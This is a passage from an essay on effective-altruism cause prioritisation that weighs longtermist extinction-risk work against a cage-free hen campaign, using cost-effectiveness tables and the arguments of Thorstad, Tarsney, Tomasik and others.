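For lack of space, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perils by putting someone, or something, in a position to manage every other risk. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2025), relies on this possibility in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes that there is only a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible, and only a 10% chance that a humanity saved today would live to reach it. Together these make extinction work 100 times less valuable than it would be if safety were assured, but its value is still astronomical. A donor who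 gives a 1% chance to the table's scenario worth 8,000 DALYs per dollar, and counts nothing else, still expects 80 DALYs per dollar, 100 times as many as from the campaign.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a constant risk. A donor who ranks the campaign first in this example has to put the chance of that scenario below one in 10,000, which is a very confident view about the distant future. But the two 10% figures are guesses too. A commenter on Adelstein's reply noticed that the argument had changed. It began as the claim that dangerous technology threatens a great many future people, but it now also depends on the same technology ending all other dangers, which many donors don't believe. Another commenter thought that spreading across several star systems was a better reason to expect safety. That would protect humanity from an asteroid, though perhaps not from a hostile AI or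 an engineered pathogen that could travel too.

### Corrections to a biosecurity estimate

Constant risk also changes the published estimates that longtermists cite. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks the biosecurity estimate that Greaves and MacAskill borrowed, in which spending $250 billion cuts the risk by 1% of its level. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who made the original estimate, assumed that without a catastrophe Earth would have 10 billion people for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. They estimated how often such a catastrophe would happen in three ways, which gave three ranges for the cost of saving a year of life.

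Thorstad makes two changes to the original estimate. It leaves out background risk, the other things that could end humanity during the million years, so he adds a total risk of 20% per century. It also assumes that the money lowers biological risk in every century to come. Thorstad doubts that spending today can do this, so he limits the effect to the present century.

| Chance of biological extinction per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk, and only this century's risk cut |
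|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Thorstad's benchmark for global health is $100 per life-year, so after both changes the nets cost less per life-year in every row. If the total risk is 1% per century, the changes raise the cost by much less, but the second row is still $1,800 to $5,000.

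The cage-free campaign averts a DALY for about $1.25. Two of the three original ranges are worse than that even before Thorstad's corrections, and the third includes values on both sides of it. These figures are based on the assumption that nobody ever leaves Earth, so they don't refute Adelstein. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a higher near-term benchmark would make little difference, but on the estimate they borrowed, it can reverse the ranking.

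Thorstad also objects to the way longtermists describe small cuts in risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the argument, supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. This calculation only works if the cut applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in the billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now, so the cut Bostrom describes as tiny requires a very large fall in the risk per century. Adelstein's answer applies here too, because if there is a modest chance that risk falls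 to almost nothing, Bostrom's figure is roughly right once it is discounted for that chance.

The third mistake concerns population. Longtermists tend to base their estimates on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold, while demographers estimate how many are likely to be born. The birth rate is already below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the worldwide rate settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. At Adelstein's price, 30 billion future lives would cost about $3,300 each, which is close to the cost of saving a life with bednets. But a projection that runs until the species dwindles away is very uncertain, and Thorstad invites readers to treat it with some doubt. Adelstein replies that if the chance of a vast population is only 1%, the expected value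 falls 100-fold but is still astronomical.

### Events that cancel the effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks how long the effect of a donation has to last. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first, a public health programme, yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, a unit much like a DALY averted. The second, research on pandemics, slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, and the benefit lasts until some later event cancels it.

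Two kinds of event could end the benefit of preventing extinction. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save, or another civilisation could arise, from a new species on Earth or elsewhere in space, in which case intelligent life would have been there anyway. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the effect survives for t years is e^(−rt). This reduces the expected value of distant benefits, just as compound interest reduces the present value of distant payments. The civilisation's growth works in the opposite direction. Tarsney assumes that people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star.

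He deliberately assumes a very small cut in risk. He guesses that if all of humanity worked on survival for a thousand years, it would raise the chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, and so cuts the risk by 2 × 10^-14. Adelstein's price implies a cut 500,000 times larger for the same money.

On Tarsney's assumptions, the research beats public health if cancelling events occur at a rate below 0.0135% per year. At 0.001% the research is about 33,000 times better, and at 0.1% it is about 3,000 times worse. Between these rates, making the events ten times rarer makes the research about 10,000 times more valuable, so no other input matters as much. Tarsney also considers this rate the hardest input to estimate, and he can't rule out anything from 1% per year down to practically zero.

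Because the value changes so steeply, a better near-term option makes little difference to the break-even rate. The cage-free campaign would avert about 800,000 DALYs for $1 million, 80 times the benefit of Tarsney's public health programme, but replacing the programme with the campaign lowers the break-even rate only to about 0.0045% per year. The speed of settlement matters more. When Thorstad reran the model assuming that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, the break-even rate against public health fell to 0.00145% per year.

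If humanity never leaves Earth, cancelling events must be rarer than about one in 80 million years for the research to beat public health. Even if they never happened, the research would be only six times better than public health and would still be worse than the cage-free campaign. But this result depends on the very small cut in risk assumed. If $1 million cuts the risk by one in ten billion, and future people get 100 times as much value out of the solar system as people do today, the break-even rate of cancelling events against public health rises to about 0.6% per year.

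Tarsney thinks a donor who is unsure of the rate of cancelling events should average over the possible rates rather than settle on one. Very low rates dominate that average. For example, a 1% chance that the rate is 0.0001% per year makes the research worth more than 400,000 times as much as the public health programme, even if the research is worth nothing at any other rate. So the longtermist option looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible views of the world nearly all of its lead comes from small probabilities of enormous payoffs. Whether to discount such a lead is a separate dispute.

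### What the price of a risk cut rests on

All these calculations need a figure for how much risk a dollar removes, and nobody has measured one. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) explains that a trial is impossible because researchers would need several worlds, some with the spending and some without. Surveys and forecasters can estimate only how large the risk is. For instance, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Estimates of how much of that risk a donor can remove are almost entirely judgment.

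Even the level of risk is disputed. When Adelstein wrote that experts put the chance of AI killing everyone at several percent, Vasco Grilo asked whether any quantitative model supported this. Adelstein answered that nobody needs a model for this, just as nobody needs one to estimate a politician's odds of becoming president. Grilo replied that superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) disagree enormously about the risk from AI, far more than anyone would about a race between two final candidates. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes one of the main arguments for the high estimates, that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power. He argues that although power may be useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that most systems would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, when he asked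 it, refused to infect people with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, but an old model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what a much more capable one would do.

The next table converts several estimates to one unit, the cost of lowering extinction or existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. It includes figures that NunoSempere collected from a forum user called Linch, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and the default settings of an older Rethink Priorities model. It also includes an estimate by Benjamin Todd that Tarsney cites.

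| Estimate | Cost per 0.01 points | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, for AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | a guess at what the whole field has achieved, divided by its cost |
| Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | gut feeling about available grants |
| Rethink Priorities' defaults | $133 million to $333 million | numbers chosen to illustrate the model |
| Todd | $1 billion | a guess that $100 billion removes one percentage point |
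| Adelstein | $10 billion | a guess about 10,000 extra workers |
| Cotra | $20 billion | a threshold for beating global health work |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | $125 billion to $1,600 trillion | estimates of biological risk and an assumed 1% cut |
| Tarsney | $5,000 trillion | a deliberately low floor for the effect |

NunoSempere's figures are among the newest, published in July 2026, but he did the work some years earlier. He guessed that the AI safety field had removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk, and set the top of that range at 2 because 5 seemed clearly too high. He concedes that the field may have done harm, since people close to it helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. (He converts Rethink Priorities' defaults to between $1.6 million and $4 million, but a cut of 0.6 points for $8 billion to $20 billion gives the figures in the table.) For the funds in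 its 2026 model, Rethink Priorities asks for data where it can and otherwise uses existing research and expert opinion.

The estimates differ by a factor of more than a billion, but they aren't equally good guides. Tarsney was trying to be as pessimistic as he reasonably could, and Cotra's figure is a price worth paying rather than the lowest price available. Adelstein can reasonably call his own price conservative, since most of the people who tried to estimate what good grants achieve arrived at a lower one. But their agreement is weak evidence, because they are a few people who share a field and often read one another's guesses.

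With 10 billion people and a constant annual extinction risk of 0.1%, a cut of 0.01 percentage points is worth a billion DALYs. It beats the nets if it costs less than $50 billion, and the cage-free campaign if it costs less than $1.25 billion. If the time of perils instead ends after two centuries and leaves a risk of one in a million, the cut beats the campaign at any cost below $100 trillion. So a donor who accepts Rethink Priorities' default figures can prefer extinction work to the campaign without believing in a time of perils. At Adelstein's price, a donor who expects the risk to stay at 0.1% should choose the campaign.

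## Should the long-run component decide the ranking?

The comparison so far includes the whole expected benefit of extinction work, in this century and afterwards, but only the effects of a cage-free campaign on hens during their lives. The campaign may also change the distant future a little, for better or worse, and a donor who ranks charities by their effects on the distant future has to count that too.

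The argument for ranking by the distant future alone has four premises:

1. The future may hold nearly all the value there will ever be.
2. What people do now changes that future in ways they can partly predict.
3. A donor's options differ more in their long-run components than in their near-term ones.
4. Donors should choose the option with the highest expected value.

Longtermists have put a lot of their effort into the first premise. According to Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Nick Beckstead began from the claims that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that its future would then have astronomically great expected value. They call the general pattern the argument from astronomical scale: A affects far more individuals than B, so we can do far more good by focusing on A. This version moves directly from how many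 individuals are at stake to how much a donor can do for them, without stating the second and third premises.

The second premise fails if the effects of present actions wash out over time, and donors who distrust tiny probabilities reject the fourth. But even someone who accepts the first, second and fourth premises needs the third to rank any two charities.

### Differences between options

Let N be an option's near-term component and L its long-run component, both measured against the same baseline, such as burning the money. The option is worth N + L, and option A beats option B when

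(N_A − N_B) + (L_A − L_B) > 0

This condition depends on the difference in L between the two charities, not on the size of L. Suppose that two hen charities each improve the far future by a million DALYs per dollar, while their near-term components are 0.8 and 0.4. More than 99.9999% of each charity's value lies in the far future, yet the donor should choose between them by their near-term effects on hens.

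Near-term results can also determine the ranking when the long-run components differ. If every unit of near-term good brings k units of long-run good, an option with near-term value N is worth N(1 + k) in total, so ranking by N gives the right order however large k is. This works only if k is the same for every option, which is much more plausible for two hen charities than for a hen charity and a wastewater laboratory.

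With a constant annual extinction risk of 0.1% and a population of 10 billion, extinction work at Adelstein's price has an N of about 0.01 DALYs per dollar and an L of about 0.09. The campaign has an N of 0.8, so it ranks higher unless it makes the far future worse by more than 0.7 DALYs per dollar. If the time of perils instead ends after two centuries and leaves a risk of one in a million per century, extinction work is worth 8,000 DALYs per dollar, and the campaign ranks higher only if its own L is above 7,999. Nobody has a good estimate of the campaign's L. A donor can probably rank the two without one under the first set of assumptions, but under the second the ranking depends almost entirely on it.

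People who say that the far future "dominates" may mean any of three things:

- Long-run effects always outrank near-term effects, so that the smallest gain in L beats any gain in N.
- Differences in L usually outweigh differences in N, because they are usually bigger.
- L is one component of an option's value, which a donor adds to N.

The four premises can't support the claim that L always outranks N. Someone who maximises expected value measures both in the same unit, so a large enough gain in N beats a small enough gain in L. At most, the premises show that differences in L usually outweigh the rest, and only if the third premise is true. The claim that L is one component is much weaker, and almost anyone who cares about future people or animals at all can accept it.

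### A difference of 1%

In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik compares two charities. One helps animals in the short term, like the Humane Slaughter Association, which makes slaughter less painful for millions of animals. The other tries to influence the long term, like the Foundational Research Institute, which he helped to found. He supposes that the long-term charity is just 1% better than the animal charity at pushing the far future in a good direction, and that it does nothing for anyone in the near term.

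Tomasik puts the future at 10^38 organisms living for 10^10 years, or 10^48 organism-years. He multiplies this by a small number, m, which stands for everything that might stop a donation from making a difference. There may be no far future, for example, or later generations may prevent the suffering without our help. The two charities are then worth

short-term charity = about 10^9 + m × 10^48

long-term charity = 0 + 1.01 × m × 10^48

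The long-term charity ranks higher if 0.01 × m × 10^48 is more than 10^9, so m needs to exceed only 10^-37.

If m is anywhere near 10^-30, the billion animals barely affect either total, and the long-term charity is almost exactly 1% better. Far-future effects therefore determine which charity ranks first, but the two are close to equally good. The 1% is also an assumption. If the short-term charity had the 1% advantage instead, it would be ahead by the same enormous number of organism-years. So a small difference in L is enough to decide a ranking, but the case gives no evidence about which charity that difference favors.

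There is some reason to expect the long-run component to favour the long-term charity, since its staff are at least trying to improve the far future. Tomasik quotes another writer's remark that it would be "a fairly major coincidence" if saving lives in poor countries were also the policy that maximised safety. He answers that there are far more short-term charities than long-term ones, so the best short-term charity may happen to have better long-run effects than one that aims at the long run. That could be true, but it would help a donor only if somebody could identify that charity.

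Tomasik suspects that work on the far future has the higher expected value, though he doesn't think the case is clear. (He doesn't mean work to prevent extinction, which he fears could increase suffering by making people more likely to settle space.) He still wanted to put at least 40% of his resources into short-term work because he felt a need to reduce obvious agony now.

### How far apart charities can be

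In his 2014 essay *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*, Tomasik disputes the claim that work on the far future is 10^30 times as important as work on present problems. People reach such figures by dividing the number of possible future lives by the number of present ones. He thinks a gap that wide is almost impossible, because whatever a charity does now has some effect on the whole future. For one charity to do only 10^-30 as much good as another, its good and bad effects on the future would have to cancel with "razor-thin exactness".

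He gives an example with four kinds of effect:

| Effect per dollar | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | 1,000 | 1 |
| Second effect | 10 | 0.5 |
| Third effect | 40 | 6.5 |
| Fourth effect | −20 | −1 |
| Total | 1,030 | 7 |

Charity A is 1,000 times as good at its main goal but only 147 times as good overall. People also move between causes. If 5% of those who join a less useful cause later move to a better one, recruiting for the first is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the second, unless other effects offset this. Tomasik adds that an impressive charity should attract other donors, which reduces what one more donation achieves. He expects many charities to be within a factor of 10 to 100 of one another, though some do harm.

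*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a reply on another blog, objects that effects may multiply. A charity that runs its logistics twice as well does twice as much good with everything else it has. The blogger simulated charities with ten qualities, each scored at random from 0 to 10. When he added the scores, nearly all the totals fell close to 50, but when he multiplied them, the charities differed by many orders of magnitude. He then argued that if total impact is direct impact times indirect impact, a charity with 1,000 times the direct impact should have 1,000 times the total. (This holds only if the indirect multiplier is the same on average for both charities and unrelated to their direct impact.)

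Tomasik replied in the comments that skills may multiply but effects on the world mostly don't. Suppose that the value of the world is peace times wisdom, P × Q, and that a charity raises them by small amounts p and q. The gain is

(P + p)(Q + q) − PQ = pQ + qP + pq

The last term is tiny because p and q are both tiny, so the two effects add. No charity can double the amount of peace in the world, though one charity can have twice the talent of another. This argument seems right about large-scale effects, but the blogger's idea remains plausible for side effects that grow with the direct work, such as the extra schooling children get when nets keep them healthy.

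Suppose that extinction work is worth 8,000 DALYs per dollar and that Tomasik's factor of 100 is the ratio between its value and the hen campaign's. The campaign would then be worth 80 DALYs per dollar, about 100 times its direct value to hens, and extinction work would lead by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Indirect effects therefore narrow the gap a great deal and make the long-run component more important for both options, but a donor with one dollar to give would still choose extinction work.

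Tomasik makes a similar point about expected value. If one charity has an expected value of exactly 0 and another of 1,000, further study will almost certainly move the first away from zero, which makes the ratio between them less extreme. But the first charity is as likely to turn out harmful as helpful, so a donor who has to choose today should still pick the second. His argument does change how donors should treat other causes. A fundraiser who believes the gap is 10^30-fold would happily take donors away from a hen charity, while one who believes it is 10-fold or 100-fold would do better to look for people who don't give yet.

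### Leaving the long run out of the ranking

In 2016 Animal Charity Evaluators estimated how much good two charities might do in the medium to long term, but left the estimates out of its reviews and recommendations. The charities were New Harvest, which promotes meat and other animal products grown from cells, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for some animals. Both work mainly for medium- to long-term change, which the reviewers took to mean roughly anything more than five years away or at the end of many steps.

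They did this even though they thought that the animals of the future probably far outnumber those alive now, so that most of the expected impact of animal charities lies in long-term change, provided that charities can influence it. They gave several reasons:

- It would be unfair to count long-term effects for two charities and not for the rest, and estimating them for every charity would take a lot of staff time.
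- Long-term estimates may run too high, because researchers are comfortable writing down huge benefits but uncomfortable writing down a probability below, say, 0.01%.
- The reviewers understood long-term effects too poorly to say which of the most promising charities had better ones.
- Readers tend to take a number as more certain than its authors intend, and a long-term estimate would need even more qualifications than usual.
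- Such estimates would require many more subjective figures. The reviewers already valued moving a hen out of a cage at 10% of sparing an animal from farming altogether, and people they spoke to had suggested anything from 0% to 50%.

The worry about small probabilities is well founded. If the true chance of success is one in a million and a researcher writes one in 10,000 because anything lower feels overconfident, the estimate is 100 times too high, and nobody is likely to notice.

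The reviewers' inability to tell charities apart matters most for the ranking. If they have no idea which of two charities has the larger L, they can compare them only on N, however much of the total value lies in L. Tomasik would answer that after years of study the expected difference in L is very unlikely to be exactly zero, and that with a large enough future even a tiny difference far outweighs N. That is true, but the reviewers hadn't done those years of study and couldn't have replaced them by guessing.

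Banning battery cages might make people more complacent about eating animal products, or it might set a precedent for further reforms. Reviewers at Animal Charity Evaluators thought the precedent mattered more, but they were quite uncertain. They also thought short-term social change might be one of the best ways to bring about long-term change. If so, survey results and press coverage would be some evidence about long-run effects, and ranking animal charities by near-term results would be a reasonable shortcut. The shortcut is harder to defend when comparing animal charities with pandemic research, which would change the future in a completely different way.

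Animal Charity Evaluators later gave the long run a small formal role. Its *Recommendation Criteria for Animal Advocacy Charities* describes the method as revised in 2022. Reviewers score a charity's intended outcomes and its methods by scale, tractability and neglect, with long-term impacts as "an additional factor" in both scores. They give high priority to better welfare standards, animal-free products and a stronger movement, and lower priority to spreading the view that species doesn't matter morally. A reviewer who considered only the long run might well have put spreading that view near the top.

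### Every cause has a long run

Adelstein does rank whole causes in *which cause area is best*. He puts political donations with longtermist aims first, followed by growing the effective altruism movement, other longtermist donations, animal welfare and global health. He ranks longtermist work above animal welfare and global health because of the size of the future, from which he gets his figure of 10^26 lives per dollar. He places growing the movement above most longtermist donations because a bigger movement would supply the talented people that longtermist groups lack. But new recruits take years to become useful, and AI may be advancing too fast for them to help in time.

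His comparison of animal welfare with global health shows how long-run effects can decide a close comparison. He uses Tomasik's estimate that a dollar given to malaria nets prevents about 14,000 years of insect life, because people reduce insect populations. He counts this as a benefit because he thinks most insects have bad lives. After discounting for insects' weaker feelings and for uncertainty, he concludes that a dollar for nets prevents the equivalent of 3,900 painful chicken deaths, while a dollar for chicken campaigns spares chickens ten years in a cage. That is about one death for each day in a cage, and he isn't sure which is worse. He therefore considers the long run, in which campaigns might change laws and attitudes that affect far more animals, while nets probably wouldn't.

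Vasco Grilo challenged the method in the comments on *which cause area is best*. If the long-term benefits of preventing extinction are much larger than the near-term ones, he asked, shouldn't the same be true of animal welfare and global health? GiveWell's top charities save about 0.0002 lives per dollar, compared with 10^26 for longtermist donations, which would make them 2 × 10^-30 times as good. Grilo doubted that Adelstein believed this, because Adelstein would then rank global health first only if $10 billion cut extinction risk by less than 2 × 10^-32 percentage points. Adelstein had assumed a cut of 0.01 percentage points.

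Adelstein agreed that the long-term effects of animal welfare are "much bigger" than its near-term benefits. He said he wouldn't go as far as 2 × 10^-30, given moral uncertainty, though he gave some credence to a trade-off that extreme. He also said that there was no perfect method for comparing long-term effects across causes and that people have to use their best judgment. Grilo answered that he was looking for any comparison, even an imperfect one. He suggested that benefits over the next few decades might be a good proxy for total benefits, which he thought would put global health ahead of work on global catastrophes.

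Grilo is right to criticise the figure of 2 × 10^-30, because it divides the N of nets by the L of longtermist donations. If nets have even a hundredth of the long-run effect of longtermist donations, they are worth 10^24 future lives per dollar on Adelstein's numbers, and the 0.0002 lives they save directly are negligible by comparison. Grilo's objection that Adelstein made no comparison is less fair. Adelstein did argue that most future welfare will belong to digital minds, and that longtermist work has a more direct route to helping them than animal campaigns do. That is a reason to expect a difference in L, but he did not estimate its size.

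Grilo's proxy also needs a defence, because it assumes that the ratio of long-run to near-term good is about the same for malaria nets, hen welfare and pandemic research. If preventing extinction preserves a long and valuable future, there is no obvious reason why that ratio should be the same for a malaria net. Neither of them has estimated L for two causes by the same method, so neither ranking follows from the evidence given.

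### Does value add up?

Writing an option's value as N + L assumes that a hen's better year and a happy life a million years from now each add a separate amount to the total. Philosophers call theories that make this assumption additive. Total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, is additive, but average utilitarianism, which ranks them by average welfare, isn't.

Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. Under total utilitarianism, creating the new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. Under average utilitarianism, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because the average would stay below 1.5 however many people we added. The vast number of possible future people may therefore give an average utilitarian no reason to prioritise survival.

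Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in the published version of their paper, show that this depends on how many other individuals exist. Suppose that a background population of Z individuals exists whatever we do, with an average welfare of z. Adding n individuals with a welfare of w raises the average by

n(w − z) ÷ (Z + n)

If n is much larger than Z, this is close to w − z, and adding people barely changes it. If Z is much larger than n, it is close to n(w − z) ÷ Z, which grows in proportion to n, as a sum would.

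The background population includes every animal that has ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that there have been at least 100 billion wild mammals at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them die each year. This gives more than 6 × 10^17 past mammals. Including all vertebrates over the past 500 million years raises the figure to 5 × 10^20. Weighting the mammals by lifespan and by neurons in the cortex, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, still gives about 10^13, a thousand times the number of people alive today.

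They then ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to make an existential catastrophe less likely. In their example, ten billion people live now with a welfare of 1, and 10^17 people will live later with a welfare of 2 if there is no catastrophe. The background population has an average welfare of 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The table applies their results to a one-in-100-million reduction in that chance.

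| Theory | Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | none | 0.000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 | 0.004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 | 20% |
| Total utilitarianism | any | 20% |

So a donor can't dismiss the far future just by caring about average welfare. The same reasoning applies to hens, since a gain in their welfare raises the average by that gain divided by the whole population. If the background population is large enough, even an average utilitarian in effect compares sums, and can still use N + L.

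But if the future could hold 10^52 lives, as Nick Bostrom has estimated, the animals in Earth's past are far too few to make the two theories agree. Tarsney and Thomas point out that most of the universe is out of our reach, so any alien civilisations could form a much larger background population, but they admit that this is speculative. And if the background population has a higher average welfare than our descendants will have, average utilitarianism counts our descendants' existence as a loss. The results also cover theories that depend only on how many individuals exist at each level of welfare, so they don't apply to the view that creating a happy person does no good because nobody would have missed out.

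We could try to avoid these conclusions by ignoring everyone our choices can't affect, such as the animals of the past. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It may also fail to avoid the conclusions, because most choices will barely change how well wild animals fare over the next century, and those animals alone include at least 10^12 mammals.

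### People in cages

Jacob Eliosoff, a board member of The Humane League writing in a personal capacity, tests the conclusion on a different case. In *How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?*, he imagines millions of people spending their whole adult lives in the equivalent of battery cages. If we could free them with some work, he asks, how much effort should we divert from the far future to do it?

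Eliosoff sees three possible answers. A longtermist could say that the far future outweighs the suffering of both the people and the hens. Others could say that we should help the people now but not the hens, because the two cases differ in some important way, or that both deserve substantial resources despite the importance of the far future. He leans towards helping both, though he can see the case for helping neither. He is most suspicious of helping only the people, because it lets us condemn an imaginary wrong while excusing a real one that gives us cheap food.

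A longtermist commenter objected that something close to this is already happening. By one estimate, which the commenter thought was probably exaggerated, 24.9 million people live in slavery, and most longtermists work on something else. The commenter said that longtermists don't think slavery is acceptable but "sadly set it to the side" because they see a chance to do even more good. Others added that anyone who sets priorities does this. For example, a donor who buys malaria nets is also not helping the people of North Korea, perhaps because no donor knows how to.

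That reply is consistent, and it shows that the test alone can't refute longtermism. But the reply partly changes the case. We could free Eliosoff's caged people with some work, whereas a donor may pass over slavery or North Korea because other people are already working on the problem or because money wouldn't help much. If a campaign could free caged people as cheaply as campaigns now free hens, many donors who set slavery aside would probably want to pay for it.

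Eliosoff also worries that the future will still outweigh the present in 100 or 1,000 years, so people who follow this reasoning may never address present suffering, like Aesop's miser, who saves until he dies. The same commenter saw nothing wrong with that, and compared it to helping people in Africa before one's neighbours and then finding that people in South America need help too. That comparison fits if the earlier donations improved the later centuries, but the miser is a better comparison if their effects faded.

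Someone who believes that L always outranks N has to leave the people in their cages if doing so would improve the far future even slightly. A person with the weaker view, that differences in L usually outweigh differences in N, can free them if the campaign is cheap enough or the gain to the future is small enough. Most people who would free them probably hold something like the weaker view, whatever they say about the far future.

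They then have to explain why the hens are different. They could point to the long run, since a society that cages people may go on to cage more of them, and people have more influence than hens over the future. But few of us would want to free the prisoners mainly for that reason. Another answer is that a hen matters much less than a person. Eliosoff has already allowed for this by letting millions of people stand in for billions of hens, which makes one person equal to 1,000 hens. That ratio gives a hen less weight than a comparison of neuron counts would, and half her weight at the 5th percentile of Rethink Priorities' estimate.

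## Do only future-directed causes change the long run?

In 2014 the Global Priorities Project's *Human and animal interventions* argued that charities for people may do more good overall because people influence the future far more than hens do. The project, a research group within effective altruism, accepted that animal charities might relieve more suffering per dollar in the short run. But someone who recovers from a disease can work, raise children and help neighbours, and later generations inherit some of the benefit. The short-run benefit to people is therefore a reasonable guide to the long-run benefit. Animals don't have societies that accumulate knowledge or wealth, so a hen freed from a cage passes no benefit on to later hens. The project concluded that an animal charity can do as much good as the best charities for people only by changing how people behave long into the future.

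In the notation used earlier, the claim is that each unit of near-term good for people brings k units of long-run good, and that k is fairly stable. For animals, k depends on how the charity gets its result. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who answered comments for the project, compared a shift in human values with a more comfortable battery cage. Both might improve hens' lives by the same amount this year, but the shift in values could do much more good later. He left open whether k is large for people, or even positive.

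Brian Tomasik replied that the effect might well not be positive. Following Bostrom, he thought that what matters is how safely and wisely humanity approaches the future, which faster development could improve or worsen. He doubted that poverty or economic growth would make his list of the ten best things to work on. Peter Hurford, who later co-founded Rethink Priorities, objected that many advocates already help animals in order to benefit future animals. Ending factory farming would spare every later generation of animals that farmers would otherwise have raised, and concern for farmed animals might lead people to care about wild animals, or about computer programs that can suffer.

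Jacy Reese, another animal advocate, said that the passage on the lasting benefits of helping people would be just as valid if it were about animals. That seems wrong about the hen, who can't pass anything on, but it may be right about the campaign, because companies that give up cages and voters who ban them can influence other companies and voters.

The project had conceded this point in its original post, saying that a push towards vegetarianism could have large long-term benefits if it permanently improved society's values. Cotton-Barratt told the critics that his main point was only that we affect the far future through people alive today. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish the two causes, because a laboratory that sequences sewage also changes the future only through what people do with its warnings. It is more useful to compare how long each change in human behaviour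 lasts and how much depends on it.

### Routes from a hen campaign to the far future

Advocates have proposed several ways that helping animals now could matter centuries later. The most direct is by widening moral concern, since people who come to care about hens may find it easier to care about fish, then insects, then sentient software.

Laws could also set precedents. If one state bans cages, its neighbours may copy the ban and later go further. DellaVigna and Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied how more than 700 state policies spread over seven decades. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had it. Since then, political alignment has been a better predictor. So a ban on cages can still spread, but perhaps only among states that vote the same way.

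New food technology might end animal farming without changing anyone's values, but somebody would probably have invented the same product later. A donor who brings cheap cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) forward by five years spares the animals that would have been farmed in those years. This is a large near-term benefit, but it doesn't change the far future.

Lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that they last for a very long time, could make such a difference in timing permanent. It might happen if the designers of a powerful AI system gave it values that nobody could later change, or if humanity sent out colonies too fast and too far for later moral arguments to reach them. If values lock in while most people still ignore animals, a reform that would have come five years later may never come.

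### The case for expanding the moral circle

Reese, who now writes as Jacy Reese Anthis, has made the fullest case for wider moral concern. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) say a moral circle has expanded when a community gives more consideration to beings it used to give less than full consideration. The change needn't be an improvement under this definition, so people can agree that a circle has grown and still think it grew too far.

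Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, distinguishes two bad outcomes for the far future, one with nobody in it and one with vast numbers of beings whose lives are bad. He thinks that powerful beings may use weaker sentient ones for labour, experiments or entertainment, much as humans use animals, and he puts the expected value of the far future close to zero. If he is right, improving how powerful beings treat weaker ones could do much more good than preventing extinction.

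His argument about scale is more modest than it may sound. Work on extinction makes the difference between an empty future and whatever future we get. Work on values could in principle make the difference between the worst future and the best, which is twice as wide a range if the worst is as bad as the best is good. Anthis considers a factor of two a weak reason, since causes often differ by factors of ten or a thousand. The comparison can be written as

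extinction work per dollar = d × V

values work per dollar = q × x × V

where V is the value of a good future, d is the cut in extinction risk per dollar, q is the cut in the chance that narrow moral concern locks in, and x is the share of V that narrow concern would destroy. At Adelstein's price, d is 10^-14. If narrow concern would halve the value of the future, the two are equal when $10 billion lowers the chance of a bad lock-in by 0.02 percentage points. If narrow concern would turn the best future into the worst, x is 2 and 0.005 points is enough. (This leaves aside the chance that humanity dies out before anything locks in.)

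These thresholds look low, but the evidence on q is as thin as the evidence on d. Anthis knew of only one attempt to quantify the whole comparison, by Michael Dickens, who concluded that spreading values "may be better". Anthis relies more on the argument that the work is neglected. In 2018 the Sentience Institute, which he had co-founded, was the only organisation in effective altruism he knew of that worked explicitly on expanding the moral circle. The gap disappears under a broader definition that includes Animal Charity Evaluators and its top charities. Their combined budget was about $7.5 million in 2016, compared with roughly $6.6 million for all work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

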